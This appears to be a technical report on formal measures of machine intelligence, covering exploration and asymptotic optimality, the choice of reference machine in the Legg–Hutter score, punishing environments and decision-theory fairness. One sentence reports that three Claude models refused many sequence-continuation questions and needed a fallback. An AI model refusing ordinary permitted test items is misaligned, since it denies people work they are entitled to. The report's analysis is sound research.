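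An agent can avoid this failure by exploring more than a Bayes-optimal one would. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp explores whenever the amount it expects to learn exceeds a slowly shrinking threshold. Thompson sampling keeps exploring because it draws a new hypothesis from time to time. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that Thompson sampling's expected shortfall approaches zero, even where mistakes can be permanent.

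The 2015 table listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, but the underlying theorem covers only deterministic policies. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes Inq, an agent that explores at random and does so more often when it expects to learn more. Inq achieves strong asymptotic optimality if its planning horizon is bounded. Whether any agent can achieve it with an unbounded horizon was left open.

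Extra exploration can lower an agent's average score. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* considers bandits in which arm 1 always gives a reward slightly less than 1, one other arm gives 1, and the rest give 0. With 100 other arms, all equally likely to be the best, Thompson sampling pulls about 50 of them before it finds the best one. If arm 1 gives 0.99 and the discount is $0.95^t$, the Bayes-optimal agent always pulls arm 1 and gets far more reward on average.

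### The cost of trying everything

Leike and Hutter doubted that weak asymptotic optimality was a good criterion. An agent can satisfy it by entering a trap, where its shortfall is zero. To satisfy it, BayesExp has to take actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

Cohen and colleagues proved a theorem about this concern. If the true environment offers no way to get close to the maximum reward for ever, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause any given event or reach a point where the event becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if the agent will no longer keep getting recognisable opportunities to bring it about with some fixed positive chance. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because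 an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great many abilities to reach it, though they add that the word would not suit a chess program, which never had the ability to destroy itself. They prove a slightly weaker result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents.

The proof uses environments much like the buddies. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only finitely often, although it keeps having the chance. After its last attempt, another computable environment matches the true one so far but would send the agent to heaven, where it would get the highest possible reward for ever, if it tried once more. The agent would miss that reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep trying everything, and if some course of action keeps offering a fixed chance of destruction, the agent will eventually be destroyed. For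 example, it would have to test whether it could fly by jumping from a great enough height.

Much of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming ergodicity. Cohen and colleagues object that this assumption rules out the catastrophic failures that matter in a dangerous environment. They propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. This guarantee compares the agent with the mentor, not with the best possible policy, and it is only as safe as the mentor's choices.

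Recent work has not settled on a replacement for Pareto optimality. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* still counts it among AIXI's "nice optimality results", although every other policy has it too. *From AGI to ASI* relies on the weighted average instead. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that objective guarantees are still hard to prove for agents meant to succeed in a vast range of environments.

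Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, study an agent called AIQI, which predicts its own future rewards directly, without a model of the environment. They prove that its shortfall eventually stays below any chosen margin $\varepsilon$ if its hypotheses include the true distribution of its rewards. A reflective oracle can meet this condition. The same proof method works for a version of Self-AIXI with added random exploration, and it replaces questionable assumptions in the original argument for that agent.

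AIQI never stops exploring. For a margin of 0.1 and a discount of $0.95^t$, Kim and Lee's theorem allows it to act at random in at most one cycle in 2,000. If there are two actions, an agent exploring at that rate takes the one it considers worse about once every 4,000 cycles. If that action is always fatal, the agent survives about 4,000 cycles on average, even if it has learned which action to avoid. It still meets the guarantee, because once it is destroyed, no policy could do better.

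## Can one reference machine be justified over the others?

A badly chosen reference machine distorts scores by giving a few environments far too much weight. Equal weights would avoid this and remove the need to choose a machine, but they are possible only for a finite class of environments. For such a class, Hibbard (2008) showed in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that, under one condition, equal weights give every agent the same score.

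### Equal weights make all agents equal

Hibbard replaces programs with finite-state machines. Each machine has numbered states and a table that gives the next state, observation and reward for each state and action. All machines with the same number of states get the same weight, provided they never return to an earlier state during the test.

The proof pairs tables that differ in only one cell. Suppose the possible rewards are 0 and 1. Each table with a 0 for "left" in state 5, for example, is paired with the table that has a 1 there and the same entries everywhere else. An agent can't tell the two tables apart before it uses that cell, and it uses the cell at most once. Over all tables, its next reward is therefore as likely to be 1 as 0, whatever it has seen and whatever it does, so every agent scores 0.5, the average of the possible rewards.

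Without the condition, equal weights can give agents different scores, as an example derived here shows. The machines in the example have a single state and two actions, which gives four equally weighted reward tables, and the test lasts two cycles. One agent goes left, then repeats the action if it was rewarded and switches if it wasn't. It earns 0.5 on average in the first cycle and 0.75 in the second, while an agent that always goes left earns 0.5 in both. The switching agent does better because the same state comes back, so it can use the first reward to choose its second action.

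Hibbard defends his condition on physical grounds. By the second law of thermodynamics, the universe never returns to exactly the same state, but people still learn from the past because situations resemble one another. He concludes that a useful measure must weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past.

Results like Hibbard's are called no-free-lunch theorems. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives one for classification, where an algorithm sees the correct labels of some items and guesses the rest. If there are two labels and all ways of labelling the items are equally likely, every algorithm gets half of its guesses wrong on average, because the labels it has seen provide no information about the others.

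### What can a preference for simplicity justify?

Lattimore and Hutter reply that problems are not equally likely and that simple ones deserve more weight. They prove that with weights based on program length, some algorithm does better than chance when only a fixed number of items remain unlabelled and the total number of items is large enough. The algorithm guesses 1 if every label so far has been 1. The rule "every label is 1" has a short program, so as the number of items grows, its weight stays above some fixed level, while the weights of rules that break the pattern only among the last few items shrink towards zero. On all other data, the algorithm does no worse than chance.

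Lattimore and Hutter call this proposition "extremely weak". It also leaves the choice of machine open, because how many items are "enough" depends on the machine. For example, if a machine had a very short program for the rule "1 for the first million items, then 0", guessing 0 would be better at the end of a test of slightly more than a million items. They argue that a simplicity bias is universal because it favours no class of structured problems over another. But any particular machine favours some classes, by an amount that the invariance theorem bounds only by a constant.

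One might hope that experience could tell us which bias to use. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example with functions that map the numbers 0 to 18 to the same range. Three values are known: $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$. Most people would guess that $f(x)=x$ and so $f(0)=0$. But with arithmetic that wraps around at 19, the function

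$$f(x)=x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$$

fits the data too, and it gives $f(0)=9$. In total, $19^{16}$ functions fit, and each of the 19 possible values of $f(0)$ occurs in the same number of them. Earlier problems of this kind don't help. A list of past functions is itself a set of data, and equally many continuations of the list predict each possible next function. Ebtekar and colleagues say the same of evolution: if the first creatures had computed uniformly random functions, the survivors of three tests would do no better than chance on the fourth.

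A learner therefore needs some bias from the start, but these theorems do not show that the bias should be towards short programs. Charles Manski's objection to Occam's razor in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* applies here. Even if the razor is a good guide for an agent choosing between hypotheses, it may not be one for an examiner choosing between tests.

Hibbard similarly objects to giving shorter programs more weight. Shorter programs are better when they are used to predict data, but the Legg–Hutter score uses programs as environments to test agents. Longer programs make harder tests, so they arguably deserve more weight. Hibbard prefers a finite class of environments partly because it allows this, whereas the weights in an infinite class must eventually shrink.

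### Hibbard's limits on programs

Seven years before Leike and Hutter's paper, Hibbard also proved that for any environment $\mu$, some reference machine makes every agent's score depend almost entirely on $\mu$. Like the machine in the proof about traditionally equivalent agents, his machine gives $\mu$ a one-bit program and adds a prefix to the programs for all the other environments. With a prefix of 11 zeros, $\mu$ has a weight of 1/2 and all the others together have less than 1/1,000, so every agent's score is within 0.001 of half its value in $\mu$.

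He applied this to AIXI as well. An environment can store a finite table of AIXI's possible behaviour in the first $n$ steps, then give AIXI a reward of 0 and some other agent a reward of 1 at each of those steps. If most of the discount weight falls within those steps, the other agent can outscore AIXI on the new machine. In the journal version, *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2011), Hibbard concludes that the measure is biased unless one constrains the machine in some way.

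The constraint he proposed in 2008 requires the examiner to write environments in an ordinary programming language, with fixed memory and no recursion, so that each one is a finite-state machine. Programs must also fall between a minimum and a maximum length. Actions and observations are numbers, because short numerical programs tend to respond similarly to similar actions, as the physical world does.

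The lower limit is meant to stop a few very short programs from dominating. If all programs are exactly 20 bits long and have equal weights, each gets about one millionth of the total. But many programs can define the same environment, so a single environment can still dominate. In a language where every program that begins with 1 computes $\mu$, half of the 20-bit programs compute $\mu$, which therefore gets half the total weight. Leike and Hutter's indifference prior also satisfies a lower limit, because its machine has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, yet it gives all policies the same score. Most of the protection therefore comes from requiring the language to be "ordinary", which is a matter of judgement and has no mathematical definition.

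The constraint also leaves only finitely many computable environments in the class, so the measure is no longer universal. Hibbard accepts this. He thinks a measure's usefulness depends on how well its weights reflect our world.

### Letting machines weigh one another

Perhaps we could identify natural machines by how easily other machines emulate them. Markus Müller explored this idea in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), assuming that unnatural machines are hard to emulate. He studied a random process in which each machine reads random bits until they make it emulate another machine, which then takes over. If the share of time spent on each machine settled to fixed values, these values would be weights that did not depend on any initial choice.

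Suppose there are two machines, A and B, where A needs three bits to emulate B, and B needs one bit to emulate A. In each round, the process moves from A to B with probability 1/8 and from B to A with probability 1/2, and otherwise stays put. In the long run it spends 4/5 of its time on A, the easier machine to emulate. Müller proved that no such long-run, or stationary, distribution exists for the set of all machines. One can exist for a restricted set, but then someone has to choose the set.

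Requiring short compilers in both directions has a similar problem, because someone has to choose the standard machine $U$ for the comparison. If they choose a dogmatic machine instead, that machine passes with an empty compiler, and $U$ may need a long one.

Even with an agreed $U$, the limit on compiler length has to be very small. If the compilers between $U$ and each accepted machine are at most 5 bits long in both directions, the compilers between two accepted machines can be 10 bits long. As derived earlier, the invariance theorem alone then guarantees the order of A and B only if A's score is more than a million times B's.

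### Averaging over machines

One could average over all the machines instead of choosing one. Young (2026) studies this approach for prediction in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*. A hyperprior assigns each universal machine a weight, and the predictor uses these weights to average the machines' universal priors.

Young proves that the class of mixtures of universal mixtures is exactly the class of universal mixtures. Every average over machines is therefore the prior of some single universal machine. Conversely, every universal prior, including a dogmatic one, is an average over machines under some hyperprior.

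In the earlier example, agent A led agent B by 0.5 to 0.375 on one machine, and B led by 0.75 to 0.125 on the other. If we average the scores with weight $h$ on the first machine and $1-h$ on the second, A scores $0.125+0.375h$ and B scores $0.75-0.375h$, so A leads only if $h$ is above 5/6. An even split puts B ahead. Anyone defending either ranking therefore has to justify their choice of $h$.

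Unlike a single fixed machine, the hierarchy can learn from a whole dataset of separate sequences. Each sequence shifts weight towards the machines that predicted it well. If the true source has a weight of 1/1,024 in the hyperprior, the predictor's total excess loss on the dataset stays below 10 bits, which averages less than 0.01 bits per sequence over 1,000 sequences. An examiner could in principle use a collection of real environments to choose a machine in the same way. The collection would then determine much of the ranking, but the hyperprior would still affect whatever the collection leaves undecided. Young notes that the method depends on the hyperprior just as ordinary universal prediction depends on the machine.

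### Agreeing on a common machine

Ebtekar and colleagues give up the search for absolute simplicity and instead prefer programs that are short given all the information a predictor already has. They call this information the predictor's information vantage point. For someone who knows where to find a copy, "Text of Hamlet" fully describes the play, while someone without access to a copy needs a description thousands of times longer. Formally, the vantage point is a universal machine with an oracle that provides the existing information.

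For prediction, they prove that another algorithm can beat universal induction with this reference machine only to the extent that the algorithm's code contains additional information about the data. For instance, an algorithm that stores next year's sports results would predict them better, but nobody could write it now. The machine therefore has a definite meaning, as a description of what the predictor can already use.

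A test of many agents needs a single machine, but the agents may have different information. An examiner could use only the information that all parties share, which would give them something concrete to agree on. This step from one predictor to a common test is an inference made here. The score would still depend on the machine, and a group with other shared knowledge could reasonably arrive at another ranking. The theorem is also about prediction, where a predictor can recover from early mistakes. It does not help an agent whose first action has already sent it to hell.

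If two parties cannot agree, *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* limits what the disagreement costs a predictor. Suppose training on one machine's mixture produces a predictor whose total loss exceeds the ideal by at most $\eta$ bits, on average over that mixture. The test then draws its sources from another machine's prior, and complexities on the two machines differ by at most $c$ bits. The predictor's total squared error exceeds that of the ideal predictor for the new prior by at most

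$$\ln 2\,\Big(\sqrt{2c}+\sqrt{4^{c}\eta}\Big)^{2}.$$

The length of the sequence does not appear in this bound. With $c=10$ and a perfectly trained predictor, the bound is about 14. It rises to about 21 if $\eta$ is 0.000001 and to about 7,900 if $\eta$ is 0.01. A small flaw in training can therefore matter a great deal after a change of machine, because the new prior may put much more weight on the rare sources where the predictor is poor. There is no comparable bound for acting agents, because the problem arises even with an ideal agent.

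### Symmetry between reward and punishment

One can also require the machine to have a mathematical property without specifying which machine to use. Leike and Hutter asked what properties a good machine should have, and Alexander and Hutter (2021) propose a symmetry as one answer in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*. They allow rewards between −1 and 1, so that environments can punish as well as reward, and they add up rewards without discounting.

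Every environment $\mu$ then has a dual $\bar\mu$, which treats rewards as punishments and punishments as rewards. Every agent $\pi$ has a dual $\bar\pi$, which acts as $\pi$ would if all the rewards in its history had the opposite sign. An agent's dual earns in the dual environment exactly the negative of what the agent earns in the original. A machine is symmetric if each environment has the same complexity as its dual, and on such a machine

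$$\Upsilon(\bar\pi)=-\Upsilon(\pi).$$

An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so its score equals its own negative and must be 0.

Symmetric machines are easy to build from any original machine, given a suitable encoding of histories. The new machine reads one extra bit at the start of every program. If the bit is 0, it runs the rest of the program as usual. If the bit is 1, it runs the rest with the signs of the rewards reversed, both going in and coming out. Requiring symmetry therefore excludes many bad machines but leaves a symmetric version of each.

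The symmetry requirement does cancel out one kind of punishing environment. Suppose an environment starts with a reward of 0, then gives −1 if the agent goes left and 1 if it goes right, and nothing afterwards. Its dual gives 1 for left and −1 for right. A symmetric machine gives the two equal weights, so together they add 0 to every agent's score.

The cancellation fails if the agent sees a non-zero reward before it acts. For example, suppose an environment starts with a reward of 0.5 and then gives −0.5 for going left and 0.5 for going right. The dual environment starts with −0.5 and then gives 0.5 for left and −0.5 for right. Suppose also that an agent goes left after a positive reward and right after a negative one, while the dual agent does the opposite.

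| | Agent | Dual agent | Always left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total in the environment | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total in the dual environment | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Contribution if each has weight 1/4 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

A symmetric machine can give each of the two environments a two-bit program, and so a weight of 1/4, while all the others together have almost no weight. The agent then scores about −0.25 and its dual about 0.25. Exchanging "left" and "right" in the environment reverses the signs. Symmetry fixes the score of agents that ignore rewards, but not the ranking of agents that respond to them.

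All agents that ignore rewards now tie at 0. In *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*, Alexander and Pedersen use machines that are symmetric except for one environment and its dual. For an agent that is its own dual, the contributions of all other environments cancel. If the environment has complexity 1 and its dual has complexity 2, the agent's score is $(1/2-1/4)$ times its value in the original environment.

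One example is a Garden of Eden environment that gives a reward of 1 at the start and takes it back the first time the agent chooses a forbidden action. An agent that never takes this action scores 1/4. If one agent takes it with a probability of 1 per cent in every cycle and another with a probability of 99 per cent, the first still has its reward after 100 cycles with a probability of about 37 per cent, while the second has almost no chance of keeping it. But over unlimited time, both are certain to take the action, so both score exactly 0.

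Alexander and Pedersen see this as a weakness of the real numbers. Hyperreal numbers include infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. If scores are hyperreal and the environments meet a technical condition, the careful agent ranks above the reckless one. This separates agents that tie on a given machine, but it doesn't help choose the machine. The Garden of Eden matters in their example only because they gave it a one-bit program.

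### Language models as reference machines

In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) builds a test with language models as the reference machines. A language model can run a program written in plain English, such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". It also assigns a probability to any text, and more probable descriptions count as shorter. A phrase with a probability of 1/1,024, for example, counts as 10 bits long. The model's knowledge of human culture therefore gives short descriptions to patterns that people would recognise.

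The task in each question is to continue a sequence. Difficulty is measured with a version of Levin's complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. For a language model, the running time is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it produces before the answer is complete. If a hint counts for 10 bits and the model needs 1,024 tokens to use it, the difficulty is 20 bits. The model is given the beginning of the sequence when it determines how many bits a hint counts for, so a continuation it can find without help adds no bits for a hint.

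Gemini 3.6 Flash, called the composer, invents the patterns and checks that each one reliably produces the same sequence. The next filter removes ambiguous questions. For example, the sequence a, b, b, c, c could continue with c, if the $n$-th letter appears $n$ times, or with d, if every letter after a appears twice. The procedure shows more terms until no rival pattern of similar complexity predicts a different next letter. Finally, the reference machine must produce the right continuation with the help of some hint, which certifies the question and gives an estimate of its difficulty. This estimate is an upper limit because the search can miss the simplest hint.

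Hernández-Orallo used three small open models as reference machines. The composer produced 151 questions, of which 107 passed the first check.

| Reference machine | Unambiguous questions | Certified questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 71 | 51 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76 | 32 |
| Phi-4-14B-reasoning | 80 | 38 |

Twelve language models then took the test, three times per question. An answer counted as correct only if all five further terms were right. For Qwen3-14B, the rank correlation between a question's difficulty and the examinees' success was −0.79. The cost of the hint alone gave −0.78. A model's ability is the difficulty at which a fitted curve predicts a 50% success rate. For the ten models that also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, the correlation between ability and the index was 0.76.

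The paper lists where each fitted curve crosses success rates of 2/3 and 1/3. The ability is the midpoint between these two points. The following values, in bits, are calculated here from the rounded figures.

| Examinee | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 159.5 | 238.5 | 151.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 150.5 | 221 | 152.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 143.5 | 205 | 142 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 140.5 | 202.5 | 152 |
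| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 140.5 | 195.5 | 137 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 132.5 | 190.5 | 133.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 109.5 | 173 | 106.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 102 | 148 | 93.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 120.5 | 78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.5 | 124.5 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.5 | 27 | 8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9 | 11 | 8.5 |

The examinees' order barely changes from one reference machine to another. Of the 66 pairs of examinees, only one switches order between the two Qwen machines, and six do between Qwen3-14B and Phi-4. Three of these six involve the strongest models, and on Phi-4 the top three are within one bit of one another. Ability measured in bits changes much more. GPT-5.6 Sol's is about 160 bits on one machine and about 239 on another, largely because Qwen3-8B cannot use many of the hints that reduce the number of bits a question requires on Qwen3-14B.

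Some of these values are uncertain. The hardest question that Qwen3-8B certified has a difficulty of 190 bits, so the abilities of the six strongest examinees on that machine are extrapolations. On Qwen3-14B the questions reach 380 bits, but Hernández-Orallo describes the upper range as sparse. Gemini 3.6 Flash composed and checked the test and also took it. Three Claude models ran with a fallback because they had refused many questions. The questions involve only sequences, are in English and draw mainly on Western culture.

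This is evidence for Legg and Hutter's expectation that natural machines give similar rankings, at least for these twelve models and this kind of question. But the three machines are a narrow sample. Two belong to the same family, and all three learned from large collections of human text, so they should assign high probability to many of the same descriptions. The test also differs from the Legg–Hutter score because the machine determines which questions count and how difficult they are, but an examinee's answers cannot change what happens next, so a bad first move cannot lead to permanent punishment.

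A machine chosen to do damage could change much more. Suppose someone trained a language model to assign a much higher probability to the earlier polynomial, which continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 58, than to the phrase "even numbers". The sequence could then pass the filter with 58 as the correct next term, and every examinee that answered 10 would be marked wrong. If the same person could see an examinee's answers, they could choose patterns that this examinee gets wrong and a rival gets right. This example is original to this report, and Hernández-Orallo did not test such a machine. The definition of the test allows any language model as the reference machine, so avoiding such cases depends on choosing an ordinary one.

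## Can punishing environments be excluded from the test?

An examiner who cannot justify one reference machine over the others could try to limit the influence of punishing environments. The easiest option is to rely on the existing weights, because the environment $\nu_\pi$ contains a copy of $\pi$ and so usually has a tiny weight if $\pi$ is complex. The examiner could also include only environments that treat agents fairly, or limit the time an environment may take to predict an agent's actions.

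### Do punishments and rewards cancel out?

On an ordinary machine, a program for $\nu_\pi$ cannot be much shorter than one for $\pi$. Anyone with the environment's program can find what $\pi$ would do after any history that arises there by trying each action and seeing which one earns 0. Adding this search to the program takes a constant number of bits and produces a description of $\pi$ in those histories. But the constant depends on the machine. A machine that gives $\nu_\pi$ a one-bit program might need thousands of bits to express the search.

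Reversing the rewards of $\nu_\pi$ produces a buddy environment, which gives 1 for acting as $\pi$ would and 0 for anything else. The reversal takes only a few bits of code, so the two environments have nearly the same complexity and might cancel. The following derivation from the definitions, which is not a published result, shows when they do.

Let $m_\nu$ be the share of cycles in which an agent acts as $\pi$ would when it plays in $\nu_\pi$, with each cycle counted by its discount factor. Let $m_\beta$ be the same share in the buddy environment. If the weights are $w_\nu$ and $w_\beta$, the pair adds

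$$w_\nu\,(1-m_\nu)+w_\beta\, m_\beta$$

to the agent's score. With equal weights $w$, this is $w(1+m_\beta-m_\nu)$, so the pair adds the same amount to all agents that follow $\pi$ equally often in both environments. An agent can get more by finding out which environment it is in. Suppose a tester acts as $\pi$ would in the first cycle. After a reward of 1 it follows $\pi$ forever, and after a 0 it always does something else. A reverse tester does the opposite. With the discount $0.95^t$, the first cycle carries 5 per cent of the total.

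| Agent | Value in $\nu_\pi$ | Value in the buddy | Added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi$ | 0 | 1 | $w$ |
| Contrarian | 1 | 0 | $w$ |
| Tester | 0.95 | 1 | $1.95w$ |
| Reverse tester | 0 | 0.05 | $0.05w$ |

The pair gives $\pi$ the same score as its contrarian but a much lower score than the tester. However well $\pi$ learns elsewhere, it cannot match the tester's success in $\nu_\pi$, because the stored copy of $\pi$ sees the same rewards and changes its behaviour at the same moment. The first-action environments for "left" and "right" cancelled completely for deterministic agents, because an agent in those environments has to choose before it sees any reward.

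Unequal weights also upset the balance, as they did with the first-action environments. For a complex agent on an ordinary machine the effect is negligible, but a machine designed to harm $\pi$ can give $\nu_\pi$ 99 per cent of the weight and its buddy almost none.

An examiner could rule this out by requiring equal weights for every environment and its reward-reversed partner. But a designer could then give $\nu_\pi$ and its buddy 49.5 per cent of the weight each, and $\pi$ would score about 0.5 while the tester scored about 0.97. The symmetric machines described earlier do not quite meet this requirement, because they also reverse the rewards that the environment's program reads and so pair $\nu_\pi$ with a buddy of $\pi$'s dual.

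### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers who compare decision theories, which are general rules for choosing actions based on one's beliefs and goals, face a similar difficulty, because someone can invent a problem in which any given rule does badly. Much of the argument concerns Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take two boxes or only the second. The first is transparent and contains \$1,000. The second is opaque and contains either \$1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time put the million in the opaque box only if she expected the agent to take that box alone. She has left by the time the agent chooses.

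Under causal decision theory, an agent compares what its actions would cause. It cannot change what is in the boxes, and taking both adds \$1,000 in either case, so it takes both. Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the action it would be happiest to learn it had taken, so it takes one box. If the predictor is equally reliable about everyone, agents who take one box average \$990,000 and agents who take both average \$11,000.

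Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, report the standard defence of taking both boxes. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and later David Lewis, argued that such problems unfairly punish rational behaviour. James Joyce argued that the predictor rewards irrationality, so we should not think less of an agent who leaves with only \$1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third theory, functional decision theory. Two working calculators that add 6288 and 1048 will both show 7336, although neither affects the other. In the same way, an accurate prediction and the choice it predicts must agree, because both follow from the same reasoning. An agent using this theory therefore asks which output of its decision procedure would be best, counting every place where someone computes or predicts that output, and so takes one box.

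They concede that no decision theory can win everywhere. For example, a mind reader could pay a million dollars only to followers of evidential decision theory, or a predictor could reward only agents who always choose the alphabetically first action. So they limit the comparison to what they call fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. They say that functional decision theory appears to do better than the other two across such problems, and that they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which it loses to a rival.

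### Which punishing environments are fair?

If the predictor scanned an agent's brain and withheld the money because the agent followed causal decision theory, Yudkowsky and Soares would call this unfair. But excluding such cases changes nothing in the Legg–Hutter test, because the test treats an agent as nothing more than its policy. Even $\nu_\pi$ punishes an agent for its actions, regardless of the reasoning that led to them.

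Punishing a particular action is fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition. Newcomb's predictor gives the million to anyone who predictably takes one box, for whatever reason, and a first-action environment gives full reward to anyone who starts with "right". $\nu_\pi$ is also fair by this definition, because its rewards depend only on what the agent does. Yet in a footnote Yudkowsky and Soares describe nearly the same game and call it intuitively unfair. Someone has a copy of Fiona, who follows functional decision theory, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, while Carl, who follows causal decision theory, might win. They suggest comparing Fiona's result in this game with Carl's result in a game that uses a copy of Carl, but they do not know how to construct such matching problems in general.

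A further difficulty, derived here, is that the same environment can have one description that mentions a copy of an agent and another that does not. A rule that rewards every action except "left" gives the same rewards as a program that runs a copy of an always-left agent and punishes actions that match the copy's. Likewise, a perfect predictor who withholds the million from everyone who takes both boxes could be described, with identical payoffs, as punishing anyone who chooses as a stored copy of Carl would. Looking for a copy inside the shortest program would not solve this problem, because the reference machine determines which program is shortest.

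The hardest case is an environment that rewards an agent for what it would do in a history it never reaches. In Alexander and colleagues' example, an agent's first reward depends on what it would do after an invented history in which it had gone right. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude problems that punish an agent for its rational behaviour in some other problem, which seems to exclude this one.

But they accept a blackmail problem in which an agent also benefits from a response it never gives. A blackmailer has written a program that will publish information damaging both her and the agent, costing each of them \$1,000,000. Once the program is running, only a payment of \$1,000 from the agent can stop it. The blackmailer is a perfect predictor and starts the program only if she expects the agent to pay. Carl would pay to avoid losing \$1,000,000, so she blackmails him. Fiona would refuse, so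 the blackmailer never starts the program. If the blackmailer were imperfect and 0.09 per cent of the time wrongly expected Fiona to pay, refusing would cost Fiona \$900 on average, still less than paying every time. The two policies cost the same at an error rate of 0.1 per cent.

Asking whether the unreached situation can occur at all in the problem does not separate the two cases, because it can occur in both. Some agents receive the blackmailer's letter, and agents that go right at the start and would go right again reach the invented history. A definition of fairness therefore has to specify which hypothetical situations belong to "the problem at hand", and Yudkowsky and Soares's informal definition does not.

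A fair problem doesn't have to be winnable either. In Death in Damascus, an old puzzle they adapt, Death perfectly predicts whether an agent will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and waits in whichever city the agent chooses. Staying alive is worth \$1,000,000 and fleeing costs \$1,000. Every deterministic agent dies, much as every deterministic agent earns 0 when an environment compares it with its own copy. The decision theories still get different results. Fiona stays and saves the \$1,000. On Joyce's version of causal decision theory, Carl flees with 49.95 per cent probability, using a random source that Death can predict. He would also refuse to pay \$1 for a truly random coin that gives him an even chance of survival, because he evaluates his options as if Death's location were independent of his choice.

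### Does the definition of fairness favour its authors?

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that fairness still lacks a satisfactory formal definition. Until someone provides one, an examiner has to judge separately whether each problem is fair, and those judgements can decide the test's result.

A supporter of causal decision theory could call a problem fair only if events correlate with the agent's action exactly when the action causes them. Newcomb's problem would then be unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares note that all three theories give the same advice when this condition holds, so the advantage they claim for their own theory would disappear. This definition is hypothetical, but it shows how much the outcome depends on which problems count as fair.

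Yudkowsky and Soares defend their choice by distinguishing procedures from actions. They argue that an agent may be unable to choose which decision procedure it runs, but it can choose what it does, and it can get the million by predictably taking one box. They accept that "this problem rewards irrationality" can explain why a theory succeeds here if it fails elsewhere. They think evidential decision theory fails when a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer while smoking itself does no harm. Under that theory, the agent should not smoke, even though abstaining cannot prevent the cancer. But they say that using the same explanation against a new theory assumes what the critic has to prove.

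They also consider an objection to their own theory. Fiona acts as though she could control a mathematical function, or a prediction someone made in the past. If this is a delusion, she may succeed because the problems were hand-picked to reward it. They reply that Carl is no better off if he is deterministic, since he too compares actions when only one can happen.

That reply may treat the two decision theories equally, but it weakens the distinction between procedures and actions in $\nu_\pi$. Every agent except $\pi$ can earn full reward in $\nu_\pi$ by acting differently from $\pi$. If an agent is its policy, it has no more choice about its actions than about its procedure.

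### What does a limit on computing time achieve?

An environment that simulates its target usually needs at least as much computing time as the target does. Limiting the environment's computing time could therefore protect agents that compute for longer than the limit allows. Hibbard's game is an example of this protection. In it, a predictor tries to match each bit that an evader chooses, and the evader tries to avoid a match.

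Suppose that from some round on, the evader always produces its $n$-th bit in fewer than $f(n)$ steps. Before round $n+1$, Hibbard's predictor runs every evader program of up to $n$ bits against the predictor's past guesses for at most $f(n+1)$ steps. It discards programs that run out of time or disagree with the bits seen so far, then guesses the next bit produced by the first remaining program on a fixed list. Eventually the real evader is always among the remaining programs. Any program ahead of it on the list either matches its bits from then on or is discarded after a mismatch. Only finitely many programs are ahead of it, so the predictor eventually wins every round.

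The number of programs to check roughly doubles with each round, so the predictor needs far more time than the evaders it defeats. Flipping its outputs turns it into an evader that defeats every predictor within the limit $f$. For $f(n)=2^n$, the limit for a single bit exceeds $10^{120}$ steps once $n$ is above 400. Seth Lloyd estimates that the universe has performed $10^{120}$ operations in its history. Hibbard's predictor could thus learn to defeat any evader that could exist in our universe, but it would take too long to run there.

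A time limit does not exclude first-action environments, because they store only one action and need almost no computation. They cause no trouble in Hibbard's game, where an early mistake never affects later rewards. In a test that allowed permanent punishment, the time limit would not make them any less harmful.

### Ranking agents by the opponents they defeat

Hibbard's 2011 paper, *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*, used the game to define a measure of intelligence. He repeated his objection to giving simple environments more weight, and also objected that the Legg–Hutter score counts rewards from the first step, before an agent has had time to learn.

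His measure uses a list of time limits taken from the primitive recursive functions, which a program can compute with loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before each loop starts. At level $m$, the evaders can run for as long as the largest of the first $m$ limits. An agent's intelligence is the highest level at which it learns to predict every evader, meaning that it eventually stops making mistakes against each one. If the agent's running time has a primitive recursive limit, its level is finite, because an evader that flips its guesses appears at some level. But there is no highest level overall, because for every level, some agent reaches it.

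Hibbard's measure includes punishing environments, and an agent's level is the last one before the first environment that punishes it. Hibbard suggests a list of running-time limits that starts with const

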